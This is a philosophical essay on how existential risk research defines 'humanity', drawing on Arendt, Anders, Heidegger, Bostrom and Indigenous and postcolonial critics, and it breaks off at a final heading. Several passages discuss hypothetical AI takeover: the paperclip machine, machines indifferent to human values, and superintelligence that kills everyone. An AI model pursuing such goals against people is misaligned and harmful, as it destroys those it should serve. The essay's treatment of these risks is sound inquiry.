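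Herz, another refugee from Germany, is the most useful of them to existential risk researchers. In 1950 he described the "security dilemma", in which a state that fears attack builds up its weapons, its neighbours take fright and do the same, and all of them end up less safe although none wanted a war. This gave a theory of competition between states half a century before Bostrom touched on the subject. Later in the 1950s Herz argued that borders could no longer protect anyone once bombs could arrive from the air, so the territorial state had lost its main justification. In 2003, a year after Bostrom's first paper on existential risk, Herz was calling for a new discipline of "survival research".

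Mumford attacked the experts, writing in 1946 that madmen were running the country's affairs in the name of order and security. He later described modern societies as giant machines with human parts. Russell campaigned against the bomb into his eighties. Mumford and Russell are good evidence that people combined fear of extinction with political thought long before anyone spoke of existential risk.

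Not everyone shared Arendt's and Anders's view. In 1924 Russell had written that science had upset the balance between human instincts and circumstances, and that people would need to have their instincts for power and rivalry "artificially curbed". Persson and Savulescu later made a similar argument. Many social scientists of Russell's time believed that morals and institutions lagged behind technology and had to catch up, and Hecker places existential risk research in this tradition.

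Arendt called the idea of a lag a red herring. She thought modern scientists worked with truths that nobody could express in ordinary language, so citizens could not discuss them and could not catch up. She underestimated citizens. In the 1950s campaigners explained radioactive fallout to the public without explaining quantum mechanics, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

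### Could a risk researcher accept all this?

Anders did try to tell people what to do. One of his commandments for the atomic age is that people should have only things whose built-in maxims they could adopt as their own. A nuclear weapon fails this test because anyone who keeps one is already threatening mass murder, whatever their intentions. The test is clear and has nothing to do with mastery, but it is less helpful with a laboratory technique that produces both vaccines and viruses, because it is hard to say what the technique's maxim would be. Anders also wanted people to train their imaginations and to feel more fear. *Denken in der Endzeit* (2024) takes up his call for an "apocalyptic passion" and applies it to the destruction of the environment.

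Arendt's advice is less direct, but her work gives us some reason to prefer treaties, which are promises that their signatories can renew or revise, to arrangements that work only if nobody is able to act. Heidegger advises us to keep thinking. None of the three says how to divide a budget between asteroid telescopes and pandemic monitoring.

A risk researcher could accept Anders's claim that people can produce more than they can imagine without changing much about their work. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2008, citing a study in which people offered about as much money to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. His remedy is to do the multiplication anyway. Anders would have been suspicious of this, because people can write down 10⁵² lives without being able to picture them. Multiplication is surely better than imagination for comparing two vaccine programmes, but the people who planned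 nuclear wars also knew how to multiply, and a better imagination might have stopped some of them.

Researchers who accepted Arendt's account of action would have to revise their views more, because they could no longer treat technological maturity as a safe end point. They could still work on vaccines, shelters and treaties.

Heidegger's second danger already fits Bostrom's classification, though it looks the hardest to accept. A world in which people had become mere resources would be a good candidate for Bostrom's category of irremediably flawed technological maturity. Some researchers fear that artificial intelligence could lead to something very similar. In 2012 Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn warned of machines that might take over the planet while being indifferent to what we value.

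Heidegger would reply that anyone who puts humanness on a list of assets to protect has already turned it into standing-reserve. That seems too quick, since people who pass a law to protect an ancient forest are not treating it as timber. Heidegger and risk researchers would still disagree about trade-offs. A risk researcher will sooner or later ask how much humanness people should give up for how much extra safety, and Heidegger would refuse to answer. To answer, the researcher would need to know what humanness is. Arendt and Anders call what they want to protect "the human qua human", but Hecker admits in a footnote that neither ever really specifies what the phrase means.

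## What is the humanity that is to be saved?

Existential risk researchers haven't settled what "humanity" means, and they sometimes switch between meanings within a few lines. Bostrom (2006), in *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?*, begins by asking when "our own species" will join those animals, then defines an existential risk as one that threatens "Earth-originating intelligent life" or its potential. He adds that no existential disaster can have happened yet, since we are still here. That would follow if such a disaster had to kill us all, but under his definition people could still be here after losing most of their potential.

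Of the animals in his title, the dodo left no descendants, but dinosaurs gave rise to birds, so a species can disappear while its descendants survive.

In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (IEET, 2015), Torres found the same ambiguity in the field's definitions. The Cambridge centre's website referred to threats to "our entire species". Bostrom's founding paper has a sentence about danger to "humankind as a whole", although its formal definition is broader.

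### Five meanings of the word

In the simplest, biological sense, humanity is all the living members of *Homo sapiens* and ends when the last one dies. In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Finneron-Burns uses three invented cases to argue that most people mean more than this. In "Last Man Standing", a catastrophe leaves one man and one woman who can feed themselves and have children but can't rebuild the population. In "The Stupid Virus", an infection destroys everyone's ability to reason, and people live on without complex language, art or science. In "Hell on Earth", every human life is wretched. The species survives in all three, but she expects many of us to feel that humanity is over.

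Finneron-Burns's case of universal misery is the least convincing. People in a famine or a prison camp are still part of humanity, and it would be dangerous to say otherwise, because their deaths might then seem not to count. It is better to say that humanity would have survived in a terrible state. She acknowledges this alternative and distinguishes what makes something humanity from what makes humanity valuable.

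A second meaning of "humanity" is intelligent life that began on Earth, including whatever may succeed us. Bostrom prefers this meaning because he sees no reason to think that the biological concept of a species "tracks what we have reason to value".

Humanity can also mean the bearer of future value, the long-lived "we" that will one day cure diseases and settle other planets. Ord uses the word this way when he writes of "our potential". Finneron-Burns points out that she is forty, can't sing and will probably make no scientific discoveries, yet that "our" is supposed to include her.

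"Humanity" can also mean humanness, the properties or way of living that make us human. For the philosopher Johann Frick, these include complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art and a sense of history. Hecker, by contrast, reads Arendt and Anders as saying that people are human only within certain conditions, including being born, being mortal and living with others who are not like them.

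Finally, humanity can mean a plurality of people who share a political world. Frick imagines generations that follow one another with no knowledge that anyone came before. Each might have language, reason and art, but he thinks "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost". These people would inherit no laws or promises and would have no past to argue about.

The main definitions of existential risk rely on different meanings of "humanity". The Cambridge centre's definition is about the species. Bostrom's and Greaves's are about Earth-originating intelligent life, though Greaves adds that it must be sentient. Cotton-Barratt and Ord define extinction as the end of our descendants, but their broader definition, in terms of expected value, needn't mention humans. In The Precipice, Ord combines successors with future value, since he counts new kinds of moral agents as humanity and asks whether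 its potential has been destroyed. Sundaram and Mani come closest to including a shared political world, because they count the irreversible collapse of society as well as extinction. None of these definitions mentions humanness, which counts only if somebody decides that it is part of what is "desirable" or "valuable".

### If successors replaced us

Suppose that over the next three centuries people gradually and voluntarily stop having ordinary children, and the last member of *Homo sapiens* dies in old age. Their successors, some of them genetically enhanced descendants and others machines, are intelligent, conscious and happy, and make better music than we do.

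In an article for Salon (2023), Torres lists at least six types of human extinction, two of which are useful here. Terminal extinction happens when our species dies out forever. Final extinction happens when it also leaves no successors. The handover is a terminal extinction but not a final one.

The handover is an existential catastrophe under the Cambridge centre's wording. It is not one under Bostrom's definition, and permanently preventing it might be. Ord can say that humanity now consists of different moral agents. If the successors' lives are much better than ours would have been, the handover could count as what Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a eucatastrophe. Their definition of extinction is harder to apply, because machines may not count as our descendants in the way that enhanced grandchildren do.

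For Greaves, the answer depends on whether the successors are sentient. If they were all machines that only behaved as if they were happy, humanity in her sense would have died out. Researchers have no agreed test for consciousness in a machine, so the people deciding on the handover might not know whether it would cause humanity's extinction.

If humanness consists of reason and art, it survives in artificial successors and perhaps improves. If it requires birth and mortality, successors who are manufactured and never age may be admirable, but they aren't human. Whether a shared political world survives depends on how many successors there are and what they inherit. A million beings who read our books, keep our treaties and argue about both would continue that world. A single superintelligence, however contented, would not, because it would have nobody to argue with.

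The table compares the handover with two other cases. In one, an asteroid kills everyone and no other intelligent species ever evolves on Earth. The other is the most comfortable form of Bostrom's permanent stagnation.

| Meaning of "humanity" | Asteroid | Handover | Contented stagnation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological species | Lost | Lost | Survives |
| Earth-originating intelligent life | Lost | Survives | Survives |
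| Bearer of future value | Lost | Survives | Survives, but achieves little of what Bostrom hopes for |
| Humanness | Lost | Depends on which properties matter | Survives |
| People sharing a political world | Lost | Depends on numbers and inheritance | Survives |

It also matters how the handover comes about. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, distinguishes going extinct, the process of dying out, from being extinct, the state that follows. Suppose the machines killed all eight billion of us and then built their happy civilisation. Earth-originating intelligent life would survive with its potential intact, so this would not be an existential catastrophe under a literal reading of Bostrom's definition. He would certainly call it a monstrous crime, but his classification would put it beside lesser disasters from which intelligent life recovers. Torres (2025),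 in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, calls the question of whether such an extinction would be bad "deceptively complex". The killing, at least, would clearly be bad, whatever one thinks of the civilisation that followed.

### Hecker's paradox

Hecker thinks the problem goes deeper than loose use of the word "humanity". Existential risk researchers want to protect humanity, so they take its value for granted. But when they think about the long-term future, they ask what technology could make possible, and they treat everything that logic and physics allow as open to change. Human beings then become one of many kinds of valuable conscious life that somebody might produce, and there is no reason to preserve our kind in particular. He concludes that this reasoning makes it impossible for researchers to say what they are trying to protect.

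His main test is artificial intelligence, where people seriously discuss building a substitute for the human mind. Researchers who think this possible often argue that the brain is a physical object that evolution produced without any plan, so engineers should be able to do the same. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the brain's existence a "proof of principle". Hecker objects that researchers who argue this way treat nature and technology as "interchangeable", since they assume that engineers can remake whatever nature has made. That assumption makes it easy to see a person as one arrangement of matter among others, which somebody could copy and improve.

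Some of Hecker's evidence about the machines is now outdated, such as the philosopher Luciano Floridi's remark that they had the intelligence of a toaster. But he says explicitly that he isn't judging how likely superintelligence is.

A better objection is that he conflates two kinds of interchangeability. A copy isn't an acceptable replacement for the original just because engineers could make it. Parents know they could have had a different child, but they don't think of their own child as interchangeable with that one. A researcher can believe that machines will one day do everything a brain does and still want human beings to continue.

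Hecker is more persuasive about what researchers fear. They often illustrate the danger with an imaginary machine that has the sole goal of making paperclips and turns the whole planet, including people, into them. The machine needn't hate anyone because, as Yudkowsky put it, "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else". The example draws on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. Hecker sees the example's similarity to Heidegger's fear of a world in which everything has become a resource.

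The paperclip machine also creates a difficulty for Bostrom's definition, because intelligence doesn't identify what he wants to save. Hecker notices that researchers use "intelligence" to mean the whole range of human abilities when they predict that machines will overtake us, but only the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are, when they explain the danger. The machine is extremely intelligent in this narrower sense, and it originated on Earth. If it counts as life, then Earth-originating intelligent life has survived. Bostrom can still call the outcome a catastrophe, but only because paperclips are not a "desirable future development".

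Engineers face a version of the same problem. Hecker argues that a machine must share our "ontology", our view of what kinds of things exist, before it can respect human values. He describes a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell for machines that start out uncertain about what people value and learn by observing their choices. Such a machine would have to identify whose choices to observe. Hecker imagines it picking out human beings from meaningless data, but this is no longer a good description of systems that learn from human writing. They learn the ordinary word "human", including its vagueness. They can usually identify the people in a photograph, but we can't expect them to have learned whether an enhanced descendant with a partly artificial brain counts as human.

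Researchers also hope that superintelligent machines will protect humanity. Bostrom expects that a benign superintelligence would virtually eliminate natural risks and reduce many human-made ones. Yudkowsky describes it as the way out of a dangerous adolescence. Hecker compares humanity to the titan Atlas, whom Zeus condemned to hold up the sky, and says researchers hope to build an artificial Atlas to take over. But he concludes that "humanity's best and perhaps only hope to rescue itself is to end itself", because he thinks any future with superintelligence would have to be posthuman.

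That conclusion depends on the assumption that people can't remain human alongside machines much cleverer than they are. Hecker asks what such an existence would be like but doesn't argue that it is impossible. It might well be undignified, and Arendt would ask what was left for people to decide, but they would still be born, grow old, quarrel with their neighbours and die.

He ends with a dilemma. If humanity has a value of its own, technology can't be a neutral instrument, and if technology is neutral, the value of humanity is in doubt. But people can value their village and also think that a spade is just a tool. The value of humanity comes into doubt only for someone who, like Bostrom, also judges a future largely by what technology makes possible. Someone who wants to deflect an asteroid so that her village can go on as before doesn't face this dilemma.

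### Abstract lives and actual ones

Højme (2019) makes a related objection in *Whose Survival?*, but he worries more about how the concept of humanity affects people than about how technology affects the concept. He takes his argument from the German philosophers Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer. In *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, written during the Second World War, they argued that Enlightenment thinkers had replaced the old myths with universal concepts and mathematical reasoning, and had then given these the myths' unquestioned authority. Adorno later wrote that objects never fit into their concepts "without leaving a remainder".

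For Højme, "Earth-originating intelligent life" is a universal concept of this kind, and the sums about future lives are the mathematics. The remainder is the people alive now, especially those whose lives are already precarious. He draws on the American philosopher Judith Butler, who calls a life grievable if its loss would count as a loss. The ungrievable include people who can't rely on food, shelter or anyone's help.

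Højme imagines that an asteroid will hit the Earth in six months and that humanity can survive only by sending a few spacecraft to start a colony. He expects most of the seats to go to the rich, the powerful and the well connected, much as Cold War governments planned shelters for officials and royalty. Under Bostrom's definition, the mission would prevent extinction whoever was on board, and a colony of billionaires would count as Earth-originating intelligent life.

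This is a fair point about the definition, but a weak argument against the goal. People could allocate the seats by lottery, and they would only do so if they thought it mattered that somebody survived. The billions left behind are also actual people, and concern for them is a good reason to look for asteroids early enough to deflect them, even without considering future lives.

His objection is much stronger when there is a budget to divide. Bostrom gives each person alive today the same weight as anyone else, but there are less than a millionth as many of them as the 10¹⁶ possible future lives in his cautious estimate. Højme mentions a new airbag that would save 10,000 people a year. It would have to stay in use for 10,000 years to match the hundred million expected lives that Bostrom assigns to a tiny cut in existential risk. With these numbers, the interests of possible future people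 will almost always outweigh those of people alive today. Bostrom presents his principle of giving priority to existential risk as a rule of thumb, but Højme suspects that it is really an imperative, because the numbers can lead only to the conclusion Bostrom wants.

He exaggerates when he writes that Parfit considered extinction infinitely worse than the loss of nearly everyone. Parfit never claimed this, and someone who accepts Parfit's comparison can still give priority to people already alive.

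Højme also doubts that a superintelligence could tell us what our shared values are. Bostrom suggested delegating part of that work to a machine and letting people check the result. Højme replies that this leaves the original problem in place, because fallible people still have to approve the answer. That isn't quite right, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. People can follow a mathematical proof they couldn't have written, for example. But mathematicians agree about what makes a proof valid, and there is no similar agreement about what makes a future desirable.

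### What "existential" leaves out

In *Calamity Theory*, Schuster and Woods object to the field's use of the word "existential" and report that they have never seen anyone in the field discuss what it means. Researchers use it to say that everyone's existence is at stake, whereas philosophers since Kierkegaard have used it to describe what existing is like for a particular person who knows she will die and has to make sense of her life with no guarantee that it has any meaning. For these philosophers, birth and death are conditions that people have to interpret as well as biological events. Simone de Beauvoir and Frantz Fanon wrote about how gender and race shape this experience of existing.

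On this view, human existence is always risky, and Schuster and Woods think Bostrom wants to remove the risk by ending that kind of existence. They say his long-term proposals would "de-existentialize the human". He regards mortality as a problem to be solved, and the most capable beings in the future he imagines would replace uncertainty with calculation. Schuster and Woods compare this to a chess program that always wins, and wonder whether it is still playing a game.

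This complaint is weak if it is only about the word "existential", since a word can have two uses and Bostrom never claimed to be continuing Kierkegaard's work. It is more interesting as a claim about what our successors would lose, but even then it exaggerates what technology could do. A person who might live for ten thousand years could still die tomorrow, make a bad marriage or waste a century. Schuster and Woods themselves welcome the technologies that have helped people survive recent catastrophes. Those technologies have made life less precarious without making anyone less human, and it is hard to see how much less precarious life would have to become before that changed.

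Schuster and Woods take very seriously the philosopher Ray Brassier, who wants to remake the human condition for left-wing ends. Brassier asks what is reasonable about accepting "birth, suffering, and death as ineluctable facts", since having always lived with them doesn't make them sacred. Schuster and Woods reply that nothing obliges people to rebuild themselves to satisfy the demands of reason, and that even if a condition isn't sacred, it doesn't follow that everything about it should be open to revision. Both points seem right, and together they mean that people have to argue about particular changes, such as ending dementia or ending death, rather than for or against the human condition as a whole.

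The two sides may also have more in common than either admits. In an informal survey by Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, many transhumanists said they came to their views while looking for meaning in life.

### Protecting something undefined

Defenders of existential risk research can reply that people often protect things they cannot define. Conservationists save species even though biologists disagree about what a species is. A museum guard can carry a painting out of a burning building without a theory of what makes it that painting, but a restorer deciding how much of it to repaint needs some view on the matter. Similarly, people can track asteroids without defining humanity, but those who plan for enhanced or artificial successors need some view of what humanity is.

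Hecker anticipates a similar reply from defenders, that "humanity" for now just means us, whatever they speculate about the distant future. He calls this a red herring because it treats technology as a neutral tool until the day somebody has to decide whether to alter or replace human beings. He is right that we may not recognise that day when it comes, since small decisions about medicine and machines could settle much of the question before anyone has debated it. But it doesn't follow that astronomers need a theory of what humans are to look for asteroids.

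A second reply is that most of the disasters researchers study would destroy humanity in every sense, as an asteroid, a pandemic or a nuclear winter would if it killed everyone. Artificial intelligence is the most likely exception, and it accounts for more than half of the total risk in Ord's estimates. But in the AI outcome researchers usually fear, machines kill everyone and then do something worthless, and people can want to prevent that without choosing between the meanings of "humanity".

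The paradox does matter in the other two cases in the table. To decide whether the handover would be a rescue or an extinction, people would have to agree on what they wanted to save, and Bostrom's definition covers that only with the word "desirable". Contented stagnation is a harder case, because humanity survives it in all five senses. Anyone trying to prevent it would be protecting humanity from a future in which nobody had lost anything they cared about.

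Bostrom's defenders have a good answer to the charge that he should simply have said *Homo sapiens*. That definition would face the difficulty Greaves raised about evolution into another species, and it would also favour our own kind merely because it is ours. But if avoiding favouritism is the reason for the broad definition, "Earth-originating" looks like favouritism too. Someone with no preference for her own kind should be just as pleased if intelligent life flourished on a planet no human had ever visited, and should regard our extinction as less serious if it did.

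The broad definition also favours intelligence. Schuster and Woods cite the literary theorist Claire Colebrook, who argues that Bostrom wants to preserve an ability, so the end of intelligence counts as extinction while the destruction of a people is "merely" genocide. Bostrom does classify genocide as less than existential, though he doesn't treat it as unimportant. Colebrook's more serious worry is that people who claimed superior intelligence have a long record of deciding whose lives were worth less.

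Preferring one's own kind isn't always a prejudice. Frick argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is worth having for its own sake, and that we can cherish it without wanting more of it. Finneron-Burns answers that humanity is more like a forest, which needs new trees because the old ones die, than like the Great Sphinx of Giza, which we only have to preserve. Her comparison fits the handover. A forester who replaces every dying oak with a faster-growing pine still has a forest, perhaps a healthier one. Someone who loved the oaks can accept this and still think something has been lost, without being prejudiced against pines.

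The handover seemed a hard case partly because everyone in it made the same choice. In reality, some people would want enhanced children and others would go on having ordinary ones. If both groups flourished, the species, its humanness and the potential that Bostrom cares about would all survive, and none of the main definitions would count the result as a catastrophe. It is much less clear that the two groups could share a political world, since one would soon have most of the power.

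## Whose world is ending, and whose has already ended?

A people can lose its political world while the human species survives. Conquerors have destroyed many such worlds, and some critics think existential risk researchers overlook this when they describe a single humanity facing its first mortal danger. Davidson sums up the charge as "false universalism", meaning that prosperous people in the Global North present their own fears as everyone's.

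### White apocalyptic visions

Mitchell and Chaudhury make the harshest version of this critique in *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’* (*International Relations*, 2020). They examine popular works by scientists, political scientists and journalists about human extinction, global catastrophic risks and ecological apocalypse. These writers say they want to protect the future of humanity, but Mitchell and Chaudhury argue that their real motive is "securing white futures".

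"White" seems to refer here to more than skin colour. The article connects it with existing power structures and the belief that Euro-centric societies are the peak of human progress. In a white apocalyptic vision, then, the end of those societies counts as the end of the world, and recovery means rebuilding them.

One of Mitchell and Chaudhury's examples is a chapter the economist Robin Hanson wrote for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a book Bostrom co-edited. Hanson imagined a disaster that left about a hundred people alive, too few for industry and perhaps for farming, so they might have to start by hunting and gathering. He suggested stocking an underground refuge with "real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers" who were disciplined enough to wait inside until it was time to come out. Mitchell and Chaudhury say that he "quite literally" proposes to imprison and enslave living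 people of colour so that whiteness can regenerate.

Hanson, in *Bizarre Accusations*, replies that he meant to hire the hunter-gatherers. He argues that if someone planning a long hike suggests taking an experienced hunter-gatherer as a guide, nobody assumes that they intend to kidnap one. He adds that he didn't much care about the race of the people in the refuge, and asks how repopulating the world with people of colour would promote whiteness.

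He is right about the slavery. The passage doesn't mention force, and "disciplined" most naturally describes people who are good at waiting. But his reply doesn't answer a milder complaint. Hanson values the hunter-gatherers for their skills and expects their descendants to work their way back through farming to industry, without asking in that passage whether they would want to. If they and their descendants chose to stay hunter-gatherers for good, Bostrom would have to call the result permanent stagnation.

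Mitchell and Chaudhury contrast such visions with the futurisms of Black, Indigenous and other writers and artists of colour, including Afrofuturism and its South Asian counterpart, desi-futurism. They think these works imagine "more just and vibrant futures". In Indigenous futurism, the catastrophe has often already happened. The literary scholar Grace Dillon describes its setting as a "post-Native Apocalypse", in which characters have to work out how to live afterwards.

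Chipato and Chandler doubt that these alternatives break with modernity. They think people who look for a future beyond it tend to bring back its demand for progress. Avoiding that demand is a hard standard to meet, since almost any hope involves something getting better.

### The presumption that nothing like this has happened before

Kyle Whyte, a Potawatomi philosopher, makes a more careful case, mostly about climate change. In *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* (2018), he lists what many non-Indigenous people fear from a warmer world: collapsing ecosystems, lost species, economic ruin, forced relocation and cultural disintegration. Colonialism has already put Indigenous peoples through all of these. When the United States moved Potawatomi people from the Great Lakes to Kansas and Oklahoma in the nineteenth century, they had to adapt to a new climate and lost the plants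 and animals they had lived with. Some of Whyte's colleagues and friends say they already live in what their ancestors would have seen as a dystopia.

Whyte (2020), in *Against Crisis Epistemology*, explains how people come to overlook this. An epistemology is a way of knowing, and in a crisis epistemology people experience the present as new. They presume that the danger is unprecedented, so they think the past has few lessons for them. They also presume that it is urgent, so they think considerations of justice can wait.

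His example of the first presumption is the resettlement of Indigenous communities on eroding coasts in the Arctic, the Pacific Northwest and the Gulf of Mexico. The United States has been resettling Indigenous peoples since at least the nineteenth century, using laws, tax codes and mortgages as well as force, yet journalists, scientists and politicians describe the coastal resettlements as the first of their kind. People who forget this history also lose what those peoples learned from resisting and coping with removal.

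People have used urgency to excuse a great deal of harm. In the 1950s, when politicians were treating energy as a matter of national security, the Dalles Dam in Oregon flooded Celilo Falls, a major Indigenous fishery. Some of the people who fished there lost the only way of life they had known, and a senator thanked "our Indian friends" for their "great donation". In the 1990s a Dutch foundation and the Ugandan wildlife authority created a eucalyptus plantation on Mount Elgon to offset carbon emissions from power companies in the Netherlands. After the mountain became a national park in 1993, the authority drove the Benet people out of the area, and in 2004 park rangers killed more than 50 people. The plantation project also took away the little that the Benet earned from their land and crops. Whyte also quotes a member of the campaign group Extinction Rebellion who said in 2020, "We don't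 have time to argue about social justice."

In *Climate change an unprecedentedly old catastrophe* (2019), Whyte calls fears of ecological catastrophe warranted but wants people to put them in context. He criticizes the philosopher Dale Jamieson's description of climate change as an "unprecedented problem".

Human extinction would be unprecedented, even given the history Whyte describes, but much of what might lead to it has happened before. Epidemics, famine, flight and the collapse of governments have occurred many times, and the European conquest of the Americas involved all four. Whyte cites Heather Davis and Zoe Todd, who put the loss at 50 million Indigenous people. The world's population in 1500 was perhaps half a billion, so the loss would be about a tenth of it, the threshold Sundaram and Mani used for a global catastrophe. The deaths were spread over a long period, but the conquest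 is at least a candidate by that standard.

His point about urgency fits climate campaigners better than it fits Bostrom, who was willing to delay space settlement by ten million years for a small gain in safety. But compared with 10¹⁶ future lives, losing a fishery to flooding looks like a small loss whether it happens this year or in a century.

### Is genocide an existential catastrophe?

Bostrom's 2002 paper mentions the destruction of Indigenous peoples once, in brackets. It gives genocide as an example of a "local terminal risk" and notes that this happened to several Indian nations. A few lines later, Bostrom says that the worst disasters so far, though tragic for those affected, are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. In 2013 he included a graph of world population and observed that the Spanish flu, two world wars and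 the Holocaust "scarcely register" on it.

In *Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of *Calamity Theory*, Schuster and Woods find this callous and also think it is mistaken about genocide. One of their two arguments is that the logic of genocide is "extinctionary" even when the killers don't destroy the whole group. People who declare that some lives are worth less than others, and act on it, show that nothing in the human condition prevents humans from destroying one another, so everyone is under threat.

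The other argument uses Bostrom's own definition. Those who commit genocide want to remake humanity permanently, by removing some ways of being human from the earth and imposing new rules on everyone left. Schuster and Woods support this with Arendt's claim that totalitarian movements aim to transform human nature itself, and they say such a remaking fits Bostrom's description of an event that permanently constrains humanity's potential.

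Both arguments rely on what the killers intend or what others might do later, whereas Bostrom's definition is about what actually happens to humanity's future. If a genocidal regime conquered the whole world and kept it for good, he would count that as an existential catastrophe. But a regime that wants to remake humanity, destroys one people and then falls has not permanently constrained everyone else's potential. Its genocide may have made an existential catastrophe more likely, but that makes it a possible cause of one rather than an example.

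The loss of the destroyed people's own future is different, because it is permanent and doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. Whether it reduces humanity's potential depends on how potential is measured. If the measure is technological maturity, it doesn't, because the survivors can still reach it. But by this measure every people but one could disappear without any loss of potential, as long as the last one could still develop the technology, which is a good reason to think the measure is wrong.

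If "desirable future development" instead includes the languages, arts and political traditions that different peoples would have developed, then every genocide permanently reduces humanity's potential. But Bostrom also requires the reduction to be drastic. If the futures of 5,000 peoples contributed equally to the value of the whole, losing one would reduce that value by 0.02%.

Suppose that over several centuries 2,500 of the 5,000 disappear, one at a time. Half the value of the future has gone, which would be an existential catastrophe in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's sense if one event had caused it. No single genocide took more than 0.02%, so a researcher would miss the catastrophe unless she counted the whole history as one event. The case is plausible. Schuster and Woods quote the activist Winona LaDuke, who says that more than 2,000 Indigenous nations have gone extinct in the western hemisphere.

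So a single genocide doesn't meet Bostrom's definition of existential risk, even on a generous reading. This need not be an insult, because the definition doesn't rank harms by importance. A doctor who says a fatal heart attack isn't an epidemic isn't implying that it matters less to the patient. Bostrom even gives genocide the same severity as extinction, calling both terminal.

The trouble is that Bostrom also uses the classification to decide what people should do. His rule of thumb, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential disaster. This puts a threatened people in the same position as the users of Højme's airbag. On Bostrom's cautious figure, preventing a genocide of a million people is worth the same as lowering existential risk by one in ten billion. Nobody can measure a change that small, so even a very speculative project could seem to deserve the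 money more. The remedy is to reject the rule rather than widen the definition to include genocide. With a wider definition, people would lose a useful word for the end of everybody, and by the same calculation the larger numbers would still come first.

Schuster and Woods make a stronger case about what researchers read. In March 2020 they repeated Bostrom's search of Scopus and found 100 papers on "human extinction" and 2,103 on "dung beetles". They also searched for "genocide" and found 7,166. Thousands of academics had been studying how people set out to destroy whole populations, and how others might stop them, even though Bostrom had complained that academics ignored the subject. Their work is clearly relevant to anyone worried about people who would kill everyone if they could.

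### The human species as an actor

Historians had a similar argument about climate change. In 2000 the chemist Paul Crutzen and the marine scientist Eugene Stoermer proposed the name "Anthropocene" for a new geological epoch in which humans are a main influence on the planet's environment. If humanity as a whole is changing the planet, historians might have to treat it as a single subject, an approach most of them had learned to distrust.

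The historian Dipesh Chakrabarty argued in *The climate of history* (2009) that historians have to think of humans as a species, as well as study the history of capital, to understand what is at stake in the climate crisis. He points out that since the Enlightenment most historians and philosophers of freedom had asked how people escape oppression by other people. Hardly anyone noticed that the freedoms they described depended on burning more and more coal and oil. He accepts that critics of capitalism can explain much of how the warming came about. But the warming threatens the conditions in which humans have lived since the last ice age, and those conditions have no intrinsic connection with capitalism, socialism or any nation. The crisis may also last much longer than capitalism does.

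Chakrabarty himself asks why we should include the poor in the blame by speaking of "mankind" when the rich nations, and the richer classes in poorer ones, did most of the damage. He answers that species thinking doesn't mean blaming human nature, since nothing inherent in the species made people switch from wood to coal. He argues that humanity "stumbled into" the Anthropocene through industrial civilisation, and he sees no difference of principle between capitalist and socialist societies in their use of fossil fuels.

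In *The geology of mankind?*, Malm and Hornborg (2014) object to the usual story of the Anthropocene, which traces the use of fossil fuels back to abilities that humans evolved, above all the control of fire. They argue that humankind in general neither created the fossil economy nor keeps it going. They call the species category "analytically flawed, as well as inimical to action", and think that inequalities between humans are part of the crisis.

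They are right about causes. Nearly every human society has used fire and very few invented steam engines, so fire can't explain why some did. The story might also discourage action, because if burning coal were simply human nature, no particular company or government would have to stop. But Chakrabarty had already denied that the species was destined to burn coal. His stronger claim is about consequences, and we can't work out how much warming human life can stand from who owned the mines.

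Neither point settles who should act. Chakrabarty quotes the biologist E. O. Wilson's hope that people will come to understand themselves "as a unified species", but adds that politics has never run on reason alone. A species has no parliament or treasury, so cutting emissions falls to particular governments, companies and voters, who will disagree about who should pay.

Delestrade (2026) argues in *Universality in the Climate Catastrophe* that Chakrabarty was entitled to use a universal category but said too little about how particular people and places fit into it. Much the same is true of existential risk research. "Humanity could destroy itself with nuclear weapons" is a normal sentence in the field, but only nine states have these weapons. Anyone who wants to reduce the danger has to start with those nine, and most of humanity are only potential victims.

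Theriault and Mitchell (2020), in *Extinction*, show how the word "we" can shift between different groups of people. Their example is a magazine essay on climate change in which the journalist David Wallace-Wells writes that "we" have engineered our own doomsday and will surely engineer our way out of it. The people who burned the fuel, the people who will die and the people who will be saved need not be the same. Theriault and Mitchell ask readers to look at what warnings of mass extinction may conceal, not to ignore the warnings.

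### Does extinction differ in kind?

Defenders of the field can say that human extinction differs from every earlier catastrophe because it would leave no survivors or successors. The Potawatomi, by contrast, lost a homeland, but there are still Potawatomi philosophers to write about it.

In *What is the plural of Apocalypse?*, Carey rejects such a sharp divide. He argues that the end of a world is always the end of *the* world for the people who live in it, and that any apocalypse, however total, leaves open the possibility of a world to come. The first claim is true of peoples who were completely destroyed. It can't have consoled them that strangers lived on elsewhere. The second claim is false of human extinction, at least for humans. Another intelligent species might evolve, but it wouldn't carry on anything of ours.

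Whyte's philosophy gives a reason to think that extinction is special. He describes the Anishinaabe word *aanikoobijigan*, which means both ancestor and descendant. In his account, people decide how to live partly by imagining what their ancestors would say about the present and what their descendants will want from it. Conquest interrupted this imagined exchange, but extinction would end it for every people at once. Someone who thinks this way can fear extinction deeply without adding up future lives or believing that today's dangers are unprecedented.

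Another reply is that people can share a danger without sharing the blame. If a drunken captain runs a ship onto the rocks, the passengers may all drown although only he is at fault. Saying that humanity is threatened therefore doesn't imply that everyone is guilty. But on the ship, the people in the cheap cabins usually have a worse chance of reaching a lifeboat. Most of the disasters that researchers study would probably not kill everyone, and the poor and the displaced would likely suffer most. Chakrabarty makes the same point about climate change.

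Defenders can also say that concern for one loss need not lessen concern for another. This is true of sympathy, since a person can both grieve for the Benet and worry about asteroids. It is less true of money and research time, and it doesn't address Whyte's main complaint, which is that measures against one danger can directly cause other harm. The Benet, for example, lost income because of the plantation on Mount Elgon.

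### What survivors know

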